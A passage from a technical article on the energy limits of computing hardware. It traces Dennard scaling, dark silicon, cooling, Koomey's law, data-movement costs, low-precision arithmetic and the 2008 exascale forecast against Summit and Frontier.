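Designers therefore began to choose the supply and threshold voltages by trading speed against energy. Horowitz and colleagues calculated the best combinations for an inverter of the 90 nm generation at 80 °C. The best threshold was 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply and 321 millivolts with a 0.55-volt supply. A circuit built for low voltage thus needs a higher threshold, which slows it further. Energy use is lowest when leakage is about 30 percent of the switching power. Designers of mid-2000s processors deliberately accepted high leakage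 because higher thresholds would have forced them to raise the supply voltage, adding more switching energy than they saved in leakage.

The end of Dennard scaling has no exact date because the voltage leveled off gradually. *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* (2025) places it around 2004, *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) around 2005, and *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) around 2006. Hardavellas reports in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* (2012) that over about a decade transistor counts rose tenfold while supply voltage fell by only 30 percent. On a chip of constant area, Dennard scaling would have required the voltage to fall by 68 percent. With a fall of only 30 percent, such a chip would use about 1.5 times as much power at an unchanged clock speed, and almost 5 times as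 much at the clock speed that smaller transistors should have allowed.

### Clock speeds and cores

Intel's 486 processor ran at 25 megahertz (million ticks per second) when it appeared in 1989, and by late 2004 a Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, a doubling about every two years. At that pace, clock speeds would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2015. Instead, the fastest processors have stayed between about 4 and 6 gigahertz since 2005, and chips for large parallel machines run well below that.

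Faster transistors account for only part of the earlier rise in clock speed. Designers also split each instruction into more and shorter steps, so less had to happen in each clock tick. Engineers measure the length of a tick in inverter delays, the time one inverter takes to drive four others like it. According to the National Research Council, a tick lasted 60 to 90 such delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 in 2003–2004. As a result, clock speed roughly doubled with each generation instead of rising by a factor of 1.4. This is the main reason power per unit of area went up about 30-fold even while the voltage was falling.

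The extra speed took much more energy. If both had been built in the same technology, a Pentium 4 would have been about 6 times as fast as a 486 but would have used 23 times the power, or nearly 4 times as much energy per instruction. Intel's designs over those years fit a rule in which power grows as performance raised to the exponent 1.73. This rule is the argument for putting several processor cores on one chip. A core with half the performance needs 0.5^1.73, or 30 percent, of the power. Two of them match the original core's performance and use 60 percent of its power, provided the program can keep both busy.

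According to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024), Intel canceled two planned high-clock processors in 2004, and the industry turned to chips with several simpler cores, which reduced the power per square millimeter. Server processors had more than ten cores by the early 2010s, and some had over a hundred a decade later. GPUs take the same idea further and run at a lower clock speed. But the National Research Council estimated that simpler cores could cut the energy per instruction at most about tenfold compared with the fastest single-core designs, because simplifying a core beyond that point reduces its speed faster than it saves energy.

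### Dark silicon

Adding cores does not solve the voltage problem. If each generation doubles the number of cores but power per core falls by less than half, a chip will eventually have more cores than it can power. Hennessey (2020) gives the example of a 24-core Intel server processor that runs at 2.2 gigahertz within a limit of 165 watts. One core alone can reach 3.4 gigahertz, but running all 24 at that speed would take 255 watts, so only 15 could do so within the limit. The 255-watt estimate is low because it assumes that power rises only in proportion to clock speed, ignoring the higher voltage that a faster clock usually needs.

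Dark silicon is the part of a chip that has to stay switched off to keep the chip within its power limit. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how much of it there would be. They used data from 152 real processors to work out the least power and area that a core of a given speed needs. They then projected these minimums from the 45 nm generation to 8 nm, using the industry's official roadmap and a more cautious forecast. For each generation, they searched for the arrangement of cores that ran a set of 12 parallel programs fastest while keeping the cores within 125 watts and 111 square millimeters.

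With the roadmap's figures, 21 percent of a chip's area would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. In 2024, the average program would run 7.9 times as fast as on a four-core 45 nm chip. If speed had doubled with each of the five generations, it would run 32 times as fast. The cautious forecast gave a speedup of about 3.5 times.

In this model, cores stayed dark when there was too little power to run them and also when a program had no work for them. Even with a practically unlimited power budget, 8 of the 12 programs never got more than 10 times faster. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried ray tracing, a graphics task that divides almost perfectly into independent pieces, the best chip at 8 nm had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent of its area was dark. Their headline figure therefore applies to general programs and is much less informative about graphics, dense linear algebra or neural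 network training.

Several of the study's assumptions turned out wrong. The roadmap implied clock speeds of nearly 12 gigahertz at 8 nm, about twice what any processor has reached. Designers chose to run more of the chip at a lower speed and voltage, a practice engineers sometimes call dim silicon. LineShine, for example, could not run HPL so near its theoretical peak if many of its cores had to stay off.

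Designers did leave some chip area dark on purpose. Phone and laptop processors now carry many accelerators, each built for one kind of job, such as decoding video, and switched on only for that job. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) describes this as using more area to save power. The trade made sense as long as transistors kept getting cheaper, but it becomes less attractive if their cost has stopped falling. Making the idle area also takes energy and materials, and a rarely used accelerator may never save enough to make up for them.

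The assumption of a fixed power budget failed most clearly. Buyers of large GPUs found ways to supply and cool far more than 125 watts instead of leaving half of each chip unpowered.

### Better gates

Manufacturers have also changed the transistor itself, starting with the insulator under the gate. A thinner insulator gives the gate more control over the channel, but by the early 2000s the silicon dioxide layer was little more than a nanometer thick, and electrons leaked through it by quantum tunneling. Thompson, Packan and Bohr, in *MOS Scaling*, had predicted this limit and called for materials with a higher dielectric constant, a measure of how much capacitance a given thickness provides. Hafnium oxide has about five times the dielectric constant of silicon dioxide, so a layer five times as thick has the same capacitance. Because tunneling falls exponentially with thickness, the thicker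 layer nearly eliminates leakage through the gate. Intel introduced a hafnium-based insulator in its 45 nm generation in 2007.

This did nothing about the current that crosses the barrier between source and drain. In a flat transistor, the gate touches the channel only from above. As the channel gets shorter, the drain starts to lower the barrier, and current leaks along paths far below the gate. Intel's 22 nm process used upright fins that let the gate cover the channel on three sides, a design called the FinFET. An alternative was to build a flat transistor in a very thin film of silicon on an insulator, which leaves no deep path for leakage. Kuhn (2012), in *Considerations for Ultimate CMOS Scaling*, compared both designs with nanowires, which the gate surrounds completely. The current version of the nanowire design is the gate-all-around transistor, whose channel is a stack of thin sheets,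 each surrounded by the gate. It is now replacing the FinFET in volume production.

These shapes bring a transistor closer to 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current. They cannot take it below that figure because, as *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) explains, the current still consists of electrons that cross a barrier with the help of heat. The National Research Council put the necessary ratio of on current to off current at about 10,000, or four factors of ten. At room temperature, that takes 4 × 78 = 312 millivolts with the older, 1.3-to-1 gate and 4 × 60 = 240 millivolts with a perfect one. Better gates can therefore save at most about 70 millivolts in total.

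Gate-all-around transistors also leak. At negative gate voltages, their current stops falling as it should. In *Gate-Drain Leakage Enhanced by Drain-Induced Dielectric Barrier Lowering*, Mendez, Cariker and colleagues (2026) used simulations to trace this to electrons that tunnel between the gate and the drain, and found that a higher drain voltage makes the tunneling much stronger.

Only cooling can get an ordinary transistor below 60 millivolts, since this limit is proportional to absolute temperature. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen it would be about 15 millivolts, but the refrigeration usually takes far more power than the chip saves.

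### Getting the heat out

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling system limits how much power the chip can use. Manufacturers state this limit as the thermal design power, the heat a chip may give off without its transistors getting too hot. For air cooling, the limit depends on cost and space. In 2011 the National Research Council described 130 watts as the physical limit for air cooling, and no processor on its chart exceeded it. By 2020, NVIDIA sold air-cooled servers in which each A100 GPU used 400 watts, with large heat sinks and powerful fans.

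Six years later the company's GPUs had reached 2,300 watts, according to *英伟达Rubin平台实现100%全液冷* (钟 2026). The increase is close to what fixed-voltage scaling predicts. Power per transistor has hardly changed, from about 7.4 billionths of a watt in the A100 to about 6.8 in Rubin, but each square millimeter now holds three times as many transistors. Power per unit of area has therefore nearly tripled, from 48 to at least 134 watts per square centimeter, assuming the processor dies use all of the package's power. By comparison, a 2,000-watt kitchen hotplate 18 centimeters across gives off about 8 watts per square centimeter.

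Air can't easily carry away that much heat from so small a surface. Removing 2,300 watts with air that warms by 10 °C takes a flow of nearly 200 liters per second. A Rubin system instead runs a water-based coolant through a metal plate pressed against the processor. The coolant enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, and at that temperature rise about 3.5 liters per minute are enough. According to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's own blog, the Rubin generation is the first in which liquid cools every component and the system has no fans.

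Warm coolant is cheaper to use because outside air can cool it again without refrigeration, all year round in suitable climates. But it leaves a smaller temperature difference to drive heat out of the chip. If a 2,300-watt chip has to stay below 80 °C and the coolant arrives at 45 °C, each watt can warm the chip by at most 35/2,300, or 0.015 degrees. A 130-watt processor with the same temperature limit, cooled by air at 35 °C, could warm by 0.35 degrees per watt, about 23 times as much.

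How much further this can go is uncertain. According to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a design study for data centers in space, 3 nm and 2 nm processors are already near a thermal limit, and later ones will have to stay below about 80 °C to benefit from their smaller transistors. Cooling equipment is still improving, however. The manufacturer Frore claims its new cold plate lowers the temperature of a Rubin GPU by 10 °C and can raise the GPU's performance by 15 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C*. Such a gain is plausible in principle, because cooler transistors leak less current and leave more of the power budget for switching.

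## How the energy used per operation has fallen

A chip that has reached its power limit can only get faster if each operation takes less energy. Computer makers have been cutting that energy since before the transistor was invented. They are still cutting it, but more slowly, and now with methods that have little to do with voltage.

### Koomey's law

*Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey, 2010) traces the decline back to the first electronic computers. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, divided the number of computations a machine performs in an hour at full load by the electricity it uses in that hour. He took most of the speeds from the economist William Nordhaus and used benchmarks to put newer computers on the same scale. The power figures came from published measurements, including military surveys from the 1950s and 1960s, and from his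 own measurements of old machines that still worked.

Between 1946 and 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. The trend began with vacuum-tube computers, whose efficiency doubled every 1.35 years because manufacturers kept building smaller tubes with less capacitance. The change from tubes to transistors brought a further jump in efficiency. Dennard scaling therefore explains only part of the improvement.

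Energy efficiency grew more slowly after 2000, although a steady exponential fits the whole period very closely (R² = 0.983). The data span ten orders of magnitude, and a fit over that range can make a recent change of pace hard to see. Koomey explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he had not originally looked at the years after 2000 separately. When he did, the same data gave a doubling time of 2.6 years. In 2016, Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD reported in Electronic Design that AMD's processors from 2008 to 2016 lay almost exactly on this slower trend line.

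Koomey blames the end of Dennard scaling, which he dates to about 2000. Most authors put it a few years later. The race for higher clock speeds, which raised the energy per instruction, may also have contributed.

A quantity with a doubling time of T years grows by a factor of 2^(10/T) in a decade:

| Machines | Doubling time | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|
| All computers, 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 83 times |
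| All computers, after 2000 | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| Servers, 2009–2016 | 2.9 years | 11 times |
| Supercomputers, 2008–2023 | 2.29 years | 21 times |

Koomey and Naffziger's gains of 100 and 16 times are based on rounded doubling times of 1.5 and 2.5 years. From 2000 to 2016, efficiency rose about 71-fold at the new pace, when it would have risen about 1,170-fold at the old one.

The 2.29-year doubling time for supercomputer energy efficiency comes from *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024). The paper used data on 9,682 machines from thirty TOP500 lists, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. The figure describes the most efficient machines rather than typical ones. Performance doubled faster, every 1.85 years, so part of the growth in speed came from using more power.

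Laptops became more efficient than the trends above suggest, because they run at full speed only 1 or 2 percent of the time and designers learned to switch off idle parts. By Koomey and Naffziger's measure, the efficiency of AMD's laptop chips in typical use doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. Switching off idle parts saves almost nothing in a supercomputer or AI cluster that is busy day and night.

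### What operations and data transfers cost

These are approximate costs on recent hardware. A picojoule is 10^−12 joules.

| Task | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| 4-bit operation, test chip at very low voltage | 1 × 10^−14 |
| 8-bit multiplication and addition | 2.5 × 10^−13 |
| 64-bit multiplication, circuit only (estimate) | 6 × 10^−12 |
| 64-bit operation, whole supercomputer | 1.4 × 10^−11 |
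| One bit to a neighboring die | 2 × 10^−13 |
| One bit across a 26-millimeter chip (estimate) | 2 × 10^−12 |
| One bit from memory stacked beside the processor | 3.5–7 × 10^−12 |
| One bit from memory elsewhere on the circuit board | 1.2–2 × 10^−11 |

The 4-bit figure comes from slides published by the US National Academies, which describe a 5 nm test chip that reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule. It ran at only 0.46 volts, and half of its input numbers were zeros. For 8-bit numbers, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, laid out a multiplier circuit in a 5 nm-class process and counted every gate that switched in a simulation. The 64-bit figure is an extrapolation from the 1.31 picojoules that *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives for 32-bit numbers at 7 nm. A whole machine uses more energy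 per operation than its multipliers alone. According to TOP500, KAIROS, the French system that leads the Green500, achieves 73.28 gigaflops per watt, or 13.6 picojoules per operation.

*RPU* (2026) estimates that a wire inside a memory chip uses 0.2 picojoules per bit per millimeter. Such memory runs at about 1.1 volts and processors at about 0.7. Because energy scales with the square of the voltage, the same wire in a processor would use about 0.08 picojoules per bit per millimeter, or 2 picojoules per bit over 26 millimeters. Sending a bit a short distance to the next die can take less energy than that. *William Dally*, NVIDIA's list of papers by its chief scientist, includes a link that uses 0.19 picojoules per bit.

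Estimates of the energy per bit for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked kind that sits next to a GPU, differ by a factor of two. Ralph Wittig of AMD, on a panel at Stanford (2026), gave about 3.5 picojoules for HBM and about 12 for memory elsewhere on the board. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured three NVIDIA H200 GPUs that read 4.52 terabytes per second while their memory drew up to 248 watts, which works out to 6.9 picojoules per bit. This figure includes the energy used to refresh the memory's contents and keep it on standby, so it is the better guide to electricity costs.

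### Why data costs more than arithmetic

At 6.9 picojoules per bit, fetching a 64-bit number from HBM takes about 440 picojoules, enough energy for 70 multiplications of 64-bit numbers. Fetching an 8-bit number takes 55 picojoules, enough for more than 200 8-bit multiplications, which each use much less energy than 64-bit ones.

To send a bit, a circuit has to charge or discharge the whole length of a wire. Shrinking a transistor cuts its capacitance, but making a wire thinner barely reduces its capacitance per millimeter, because the wire also runs closer to its neighbors. The distances data has to travel haven't shrunk either, since designers used the saved space to add transistors rather than make chips smaller. Shalf (2025), in *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing*, concludes that moving data is starting to take more energy than computing on it.

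Measurements of memory chips fit this account. Olgun and colleagues tested HBM2, an older generation, and found that it used 29 percent more power when the data made every wire of one internal bus switch than when the wires stayed constant. Wittig says that up to 90 percent of HBM's power can go into moving data, mostly sideways across the dies.

Newer manufacturing processes widened the gap between the energy used for arithmetic and for moving data. Between the 45 nm and 7 nm generations, the energy used per arithmetic operation fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, according to figures from Google engineers that Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite. The energy used to send data along a wire fell by less than a factor of two per unit of length. One 64-bit access to conventional external memory used about 1,300 picojoules in both generations, as much as 350 multiplications of 32-bit numbers at 45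 nm and almost 1,000 at 7 nm.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa also measured the energy an NVIDIA B300 GPU used to run a small language model. Generating one token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, takes 3.6 billion multiplications and additions. This arithmetic would use 0.89 millijoules in their 8-bit circuit, but the GPU used 994 millijoules per token. With one user, the GPU has to read about 3.9 gigabytes for each token, roughly half for the model and half for the stored conversation. At the H200's 6.9 picojoules per bit, this reading would use about 215 millijoules. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute most of the rest to the power the GPU draws while it steps through a long chain of small operations.

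When sixteen users share the GPU, it reads the model once for all of them, and the energy per token drops to 347 millijoules, but each user waits three times as long. The comparison puts the GPU at a disadvantage because it is built for larger models and more users. Manohararajah and Thangarasa also work for a company that is designing a rival chip. They estimate that hand-tuned software would close about half the gap. Even then, the GPU would use a couple of hundred times as much energy as the arithmetic alone.

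### Sharing the control circuits

A general processor uses most of its energy to fetch, decode and schedule instructions. In a 2026 talk at Stanford, the computer scientist John Hennessy used figures from the 45 nm generation: 20 to 40 picojoules for these steps, 6 to access the registers that hold the numbers, and 1.1 for a 16-bit multiplication. The multiplication therefore uses 2 to 4 percent of the total.

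Accelerators spread the energy overhead of each instruction over many operations. If one instruction starts a thousand multiplications, control uses 0.02 to 0.04 picojoules for each. Google's TPU, an accelerator for neural networks, reduces the overhead further with a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Each multiplier holds one number from a table. Other numbers enter at one edge of the grid and move one step per clock tick. At every step, a multiplier multiplies the incoming number by the one it holds, adds the product to a running sum from one neighbor, and passes the incoming number to another. Jouppi (2025) says in *Architectures for the AI Era* that this reuses each fetched number more than a hundred times and cuts the energy overhead per computation more than tenfold.

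However, the program must have thousands of identical operations to do, which is true of neural networks and dense linear algebra but not of web browsers or compilers.

Chips could be specialized much further than GPUs are. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's company has designed one that has the structure of a single language model built into its circuits and holds all the model's data on the die. They calculate that running the model from their B300 test on this chip would use only 3.4 times the energy needed for the arithmetic alone. The chip exists only in simulation, though, and could not run a model with a different structure.

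### Memory beside the processor

Shorter wires save energy without any change to the transistor. On Wittig's figures, moving memory from the circuit board to an HBM stack beside the processor cut the energy used per bit from 12 picojoules to 3.5, and bonding the memory directly on top of the processor would cut it to about 0.2. The start-up d-Matrix told the same Stanford panel that it had reached 0.35 picojoules per bit in a test chip with 5 nm logic on top of a memory die. Qualcomm also stacks memory on logic and reports up to six times the bandwidth per watt of HBM, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Qualcomm pushes compute next to memory*.

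Designers can also shorten the wires inside the memory if they accept a smaller capacity. *RPU* proposes a small HBM variant that would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, instead of the 3.44 reported for the current generation, HBM3E. It would hold only 768 megabytes and cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte.

Each move of memory closer to the processor gives a one-time energy saving, and once the memory sits on top of the processor, there is hardly any distance left to remove. HBM is now standard in large accelerators, and newer versions save little additional energy. Olgun and colleagues project that HBM4 at its top speed will use between 0 and 6 percent less energy per bit than HBM3E, depending on the voltage.

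Fetching a byte from off-chip memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading it from memory on the processor die, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). But on-chip SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than off-chip memory, and its cells have almost stopped shrinking.

### Fewer bits per number

The largest of the new gains in energy efficiency for AI came from using shorter numbers. A multiplier needs a gate and a small adder for each pairing of a binary digit from one number with a binary digit from the other, so halving the significant digits in both numbers cuts the circuitry that must switch to about a quarter.

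| Format | Significant binary digits | Single-digit products |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 53 | 2,809 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 576 |
| 16-bit | 11 | 121 |
| 8-bit | 4 | 16 |
| 4-bit | 2 | 4 |

The square rule is only approximate, because multipliers also have to add exponents and round the result. It predicts that a 32-bit multiplication takes 4.8 times as much energy as a 16-bit one, but Hennessy's figures give 3.4.

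With very short numbers, these other parts use most of the energy. Going from 8 bits to 4 removes 12 of the 16 products, but the circuit must still add thousands of results in a wider format (16 bits in Manohararajah and Thangarasa's 8-bit design) or lose accuracy. The 4-bit test chip does 1,024 multiplications per clock cycle, only twice as many as with 8-bit numbers. The energy for moving data falls only in proportion to the number of bits.

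Accuracy is the other obstacle. Four bits can distinguish at most 16 values, too few to cover the range of numbers in a neural network. Designers get around this by giving each small group of numbers a shared scale factor. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits in total. A 2-bit version would take 2.5 bits per number and could distinguish only four values within each group. No law of physics stops the trend at 4 bits, and some experimental networks use weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1. But going from 64 bits to 4 took four halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit.

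In a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), William Dally of NVIDIA said GPU performance had increased 5,000-fold over 12 years. He attributed most of the increase to shorter numbers, down from 32 bits to 4, and to instructions that each do more work. Performance doubled about once a year, far faster than transistors improved, but the gain from shorter numbers can't be repeated.

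Progress from one chip to the next is uneven. Google Cloud reports that carbon emissions per operation are 3.7 times lower for its Ironwood accelerator than for the TPU v5p, counting manufacturing as well as electricity. The v5p had been only 1.2 times better than the TPU v4 by this measure.

The efficiencies quoted for AI chips are also peak figures. NVIDIA advertises up to 50 petaflop/s for Rubin on 4-bit numbers, which at 2,300 watts is 0.046 picojoules per operation. The B300 used about 48 picojoules per operation in the test above, with sixteen users and 8-bit numbers. That is more than three times what KAIROS uses in double precision on HPL.

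### Low precision with an accurate answer

Scientists can sometimes use short numbers as well. In HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision counterpart of HPL, the machine first does the LU factorization in low precision, which gives a rough solution. It then puts this solution back into the original equations in 64-bit arithmetic to see how far off it is, uses the factors it already has to estimate a correction, and repeats. The factorization takes the usual ⅔n³ operations for n equations and each round of correction only about 4n², so with ten million equations, nearly all the work is in low precision.

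Each round multiplies the error by roughly κ × ε. Here ε is the rounding error of the short format, and κ, the condition number, measures how strongly the equations magnify small errors. For 16-bit numbers, ε is about 0.0005. If κ is 100, the error shrinks twentyfold per round, and about a dozen rounds reach the accuracy of 64-bit arithmetic. If κ is 10,000, the error grows and this simple method fails. The benchmark uses equations that are easy to correct, so it measures what the hardware can do under good conditions.

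| Machine | HPL, exaflop/s | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |

The three American machines have GPUs with special circuits for low-precision matrix multiplication, which LineShine lacks. They kept their lead in November, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

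### Double precision on AI chips

A 64-bit multiplier takes up space that could hold many 4-bit ones, which most accelerator buyers now want instead. According to NVIDIA's specifications, double-precision performance has fallen from 67 teraflop/s in the H100 of 2022 to about 37 in the B200 and only about 1.3 in the B300 of 2025. LineShine's LX2, a general-purpose processor, has a double-precision peak 46 times as high as the B300's. AMD has kept more 64-bit hardware, but Tom's Hardware describes its recent accelerators as also built for mixed-precision AI work. NVIDIA's Rubin restores some double-precision performance, with about 33 teraflop/s from its 64-bit circuits. NVIDIA also quotes 200 teraflop/s for matrix multiplication, but that figure relies on emulation.

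Emulation works like long multiplication. Someone who knows only the products of single digits can find 47 × 62 by adding 24 hundreds, 50 tens and 14 ones. The Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, does the same with tables of numbers. It gives the numbers in each row or column a common exponent and splits each number's 53 binary digits into eight slices of up to seven digits. Multiplying every slice of one number by every slice of another would take 64 low-precision multiplications, but 28 of these affect only digits too small to matter, which leaves 36. The product of two slices has at most 14 binary digits, so a 32-bit whole-number adder can sum more than 100,000 such products without rounding.

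This scheme saves silicon but not energy. Its 36 low-precision multiplications take about 9 picojoules, at 0.25 picojoules each, while one true 64-bit multiplication takes roughly 6. Newer versions need fewer multiplications, so they may use less energy than the true multiplication. The scheme can also lose digits when numbers in the same row differ greatly in size, unless the software adds more slices.

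Emulation is useful only for multiplying large matrices, where the machine reuses each slice many times. A weather model does few operations on each number it fetches, so it gains little and still depends on the 64-bit circuits that remain on the chip.

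## The first exascale machines and the forecast made in 2008

Supercomputers passed one teraflop/s on HPL in 1997 and one petaflop/s in 2008, when Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, led the TOP500. At the same pace, they would have reached one exaflop/s around 2019. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, asked a group of experts whether this could happen by 2015. Their report, published in September 2008, contains complete designs with power figures for every part, so the forecast can be compared in some detail with the machines that followed.

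### A thousandfold gain within 20 megawatts

Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, led the group, which had 22 members from universities, chipmakers and government. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprints the group's report with later studies of software and faults. The group had to judge whether mainstream technology would deliver a thousand times the capability of the first petascale machines. "Capability" included memory and the speed of moving data as well as arithmetic. The group also considered a petascale machine in one or two racks and a terascale one in a few chips, because it assumed the same technology would serve systems of all three sizes.

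The largest system could have no more than 500 racks and 20 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. Reaching an exaflop/s on 20 megawatts requires 50 gigaflops per watt, or 20 picojoules per operation. At an exaflop/s, each picojoule per operation adds one megawatt, a conversion used in *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government.

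The group chose 20 megawatts for practical reasons, not because of a physical limit. The figure was somewhat above what the largest machines of the day used, but low enough that an ordinary computing center could still host the machine. Electricity for a supercomputer costs roughly a million dollars per megawatt per year, according to an estimate from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the center in Tennessee that operates Frontier.

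The group saw four obstacles and considered power the most pervasive. The second was memory, which could not hold enough data or deliver it fast enough without using too much power. The third was parallelism, since clock speeds had stopped rising and programs would have to keep about a billion operations going at once. The last was faults, because a machine with millions of chips would break down often.

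### How much power an exaflop would take

The simplest way to estimate an exascale machine's power use is to scale up an existing machine. IBM's Blue Gene/P, which used many slow, efficient processors, needed 2.9 megawatts per petaflop/s at its theoretical peak, so an exascale machine of the same design would have needed 2,900 megawatts. William Dally of NVIDIA, a member of the group, later estimated that a conventional exascale machine without GPUs would need 5,000 megawatts, or 1,250 after expected improvements in chips, according to *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*, a 2011 article in Scientific Computing.

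The group worked out three designs of its own. The "heavyweight" design followed the usual practice of filling racks with the fastest standard processors. In 2015 it would reach 1 gigaflop per watt if each memory and network chip used the same power as before while processors got faster, but only 0.06, hardly better than in 2009, if that power rose in proportion to processor speed. The "lightweight" design developed Blue Gene further and came closer to the goal, but would not reach it until after 2020.

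The group designed its third machine, the aggressive strawman, from scratch and assumed chips and memory that nobody had yet tried to sell. This machine needed 67.7 megawatts for an exaflop/s, an efficiency of 14.7 gigaflops per watt. (Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, round the power to 67 megawatts and so get 14.9.) Within 20 megawatts it could reach only 0.3 exaflop/s.

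Al Geist, Oak Ridge's chief technology officer, recalled other figures in the facility's 2021 account of the same report. He said an exaflop machine made from existing technology would have used more than 600 megawatts, and a stripped-down one made with 2015 technology would have used more than 150 megawatts.

| Machine | Megawatts for one exaflop/s |
|---|---|
| Conventional machine of 2011, without GPUs (Dally) | 5,000 |
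| Blue Gene/P, multiplied | 2,900 |
| Conventional machine after expected chip improvements (Dally) | 1,250 |
| Heavyweight design for 2015, optimistic version | 1,000 |
| Existing technology (Oak Ridge) | over 600 |
| Stripped-down machine with 2015 technology (Oak Ridge) | over 150 |
| Aggressive strawman | 67.7 |
| Target | 20 |

Geist's first figure is compatible with the report, if on the low side. The second is harder to match. The report's table for the heavyweight design lists 154.8 megawatts, but for a machine of 2018–2020 that would reach at most 0.16 exaflop/s. Geist's figure may instead include overheads. The 67.7 megawatts cover only the electronics, and the group estimated that cooling and power-supply losses could raise a rack's consumption from 116 kilowatts to 200 or more, which comes to at least 117 megawatts for all 583 racks. The 67.7 megawatts was a best case for the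 technology the group assumed, because it also left out error correction for the memory, the distribution of the clock signal across each chip, and the circuits that decode instructions.

### Where the 67 megawatts went

Little of the strawman's power went into arithmetic. At 0.9 volts, the normal voltage for the 32 nm generation, the circuit for a single floating-point operation would have used 29 picojoules, more than the whole budget of 20. The designers lowered the voltage to 0.6, which cut the energy to 10.6 picojoules but nearly halved the clock speed, to 1.5 gigahertz. To make up for the slower clock, the machine needed more circuits, 664 million in all.

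Each core had four of these circuits, which shared one stream of instructions. A processor chip had 742 cores and 16 memory chips attached to it. Dividing the power of each part by its speed gives the running total:

| Parts included | Picojoules per operation (= megawatts per exaflop/s) |
|---|---|
| Floating-point circuits | 10.6 |
| Plus registers and the nearest on-chip memory | 23.3 |
| Plus the rest of the processor chip, including leakage | 48 |
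| Plus main memory chips | 52 |
| Plus network and disks | 68 |

Arithmetic accounts for less than a sixth of the total power. Leakage takes a quarter, and moving data within and between chips takes slightly more than that. The network uses a lot of power because the design has 223,872 processor chips, each with 12 network connections, and an equal number of routers to direct the traffic between them. Main memory uses little power only because the design has so little of it, 3.6 petabytes.

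### Summit and Frontier

No machine came near an exaflop/s in 2015. Summit, which Oak Ridge installed in 2018, had 4,608 nodes, each a small computer with two general-purpose processors and six NVIDIA GPUs. It drew 9.8 megawatts and reached 14.7 gigaflops per watt on HPL, the same efficiency as the strawman. Kogge and Dally calculate that a Summit 6.7 times as large would have run at about an exaflop/s and used about 67 megawatts.

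The agreement is partly a coincidence, because two differences in how the figures were calculated work in opposite directions. Summit's efficiency was measured on HPL, while the strawman's is a theoretical peak that no real program would reach, which raises the strawman's figure relative to Summit's. But the 2008 group counted a combined multiplication and addition as one operation, while HPL counts two, which lowers it. The strawman was still a far better guide to Summit than the heavyweight design, for which the group had forecast at most 1.9 gigaflops per watt in 2018.

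Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, passed an exaflop/s in 2022 at 52.2 gigaflops per watt, or 19.2 megawatts per exaflop/s, slightly below the power target. Efficiency had risen 3.6-fold in the four years since Summit, doubling about every 2.2 years, which is close to the usual pace for supercomputers. At Frontier's efficiency, the smaller systems in DARPA's question would need about 19 kilowatts for a petaflop/s and 19 watts for a teraflop/s.

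So a buyer could have had an exascale machine in 2018, when the old trend in speed would have produced one, by paying for the equivalent of 6.7 Summit supercomputers and perhaps $67 million of electricity a year. The 20-megawatt limit accounts for much of the wait until 2022.

### What closed the gap

Better arithmetic circuits explain little of the difference in energy use between the strawman and Frontier. The strawman's circuits used 10.6 picojoules per operation, and Kogge and Dally estimated that a 64-bit unit in 2022 used about 10. The 2022 unit had a much newer manufacturing process, but the 2008 group had assumed an unusually low voltage. Most of the energy savings must have come from the rest of the machine.

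The most important design change was the use of GPUs. A GPU applies each instruction to many more numbers than the four in a strawman core, which saves energy on control. GPUs are also large, so Frontier needs only 9,472 nodes, each with four GPUs and one 64-core processor, compared with the strawman's 223,872 nodes. Each Frontier node has four network ports, for a total of about 38,000, whereas the strawman needed 2.7 million. Each wire also carries about twice as much data per second as the group had assumed. Both machines use similar dragonfly networks, in which groups of routers have direct links to one another so that a message passes through only a few routers.

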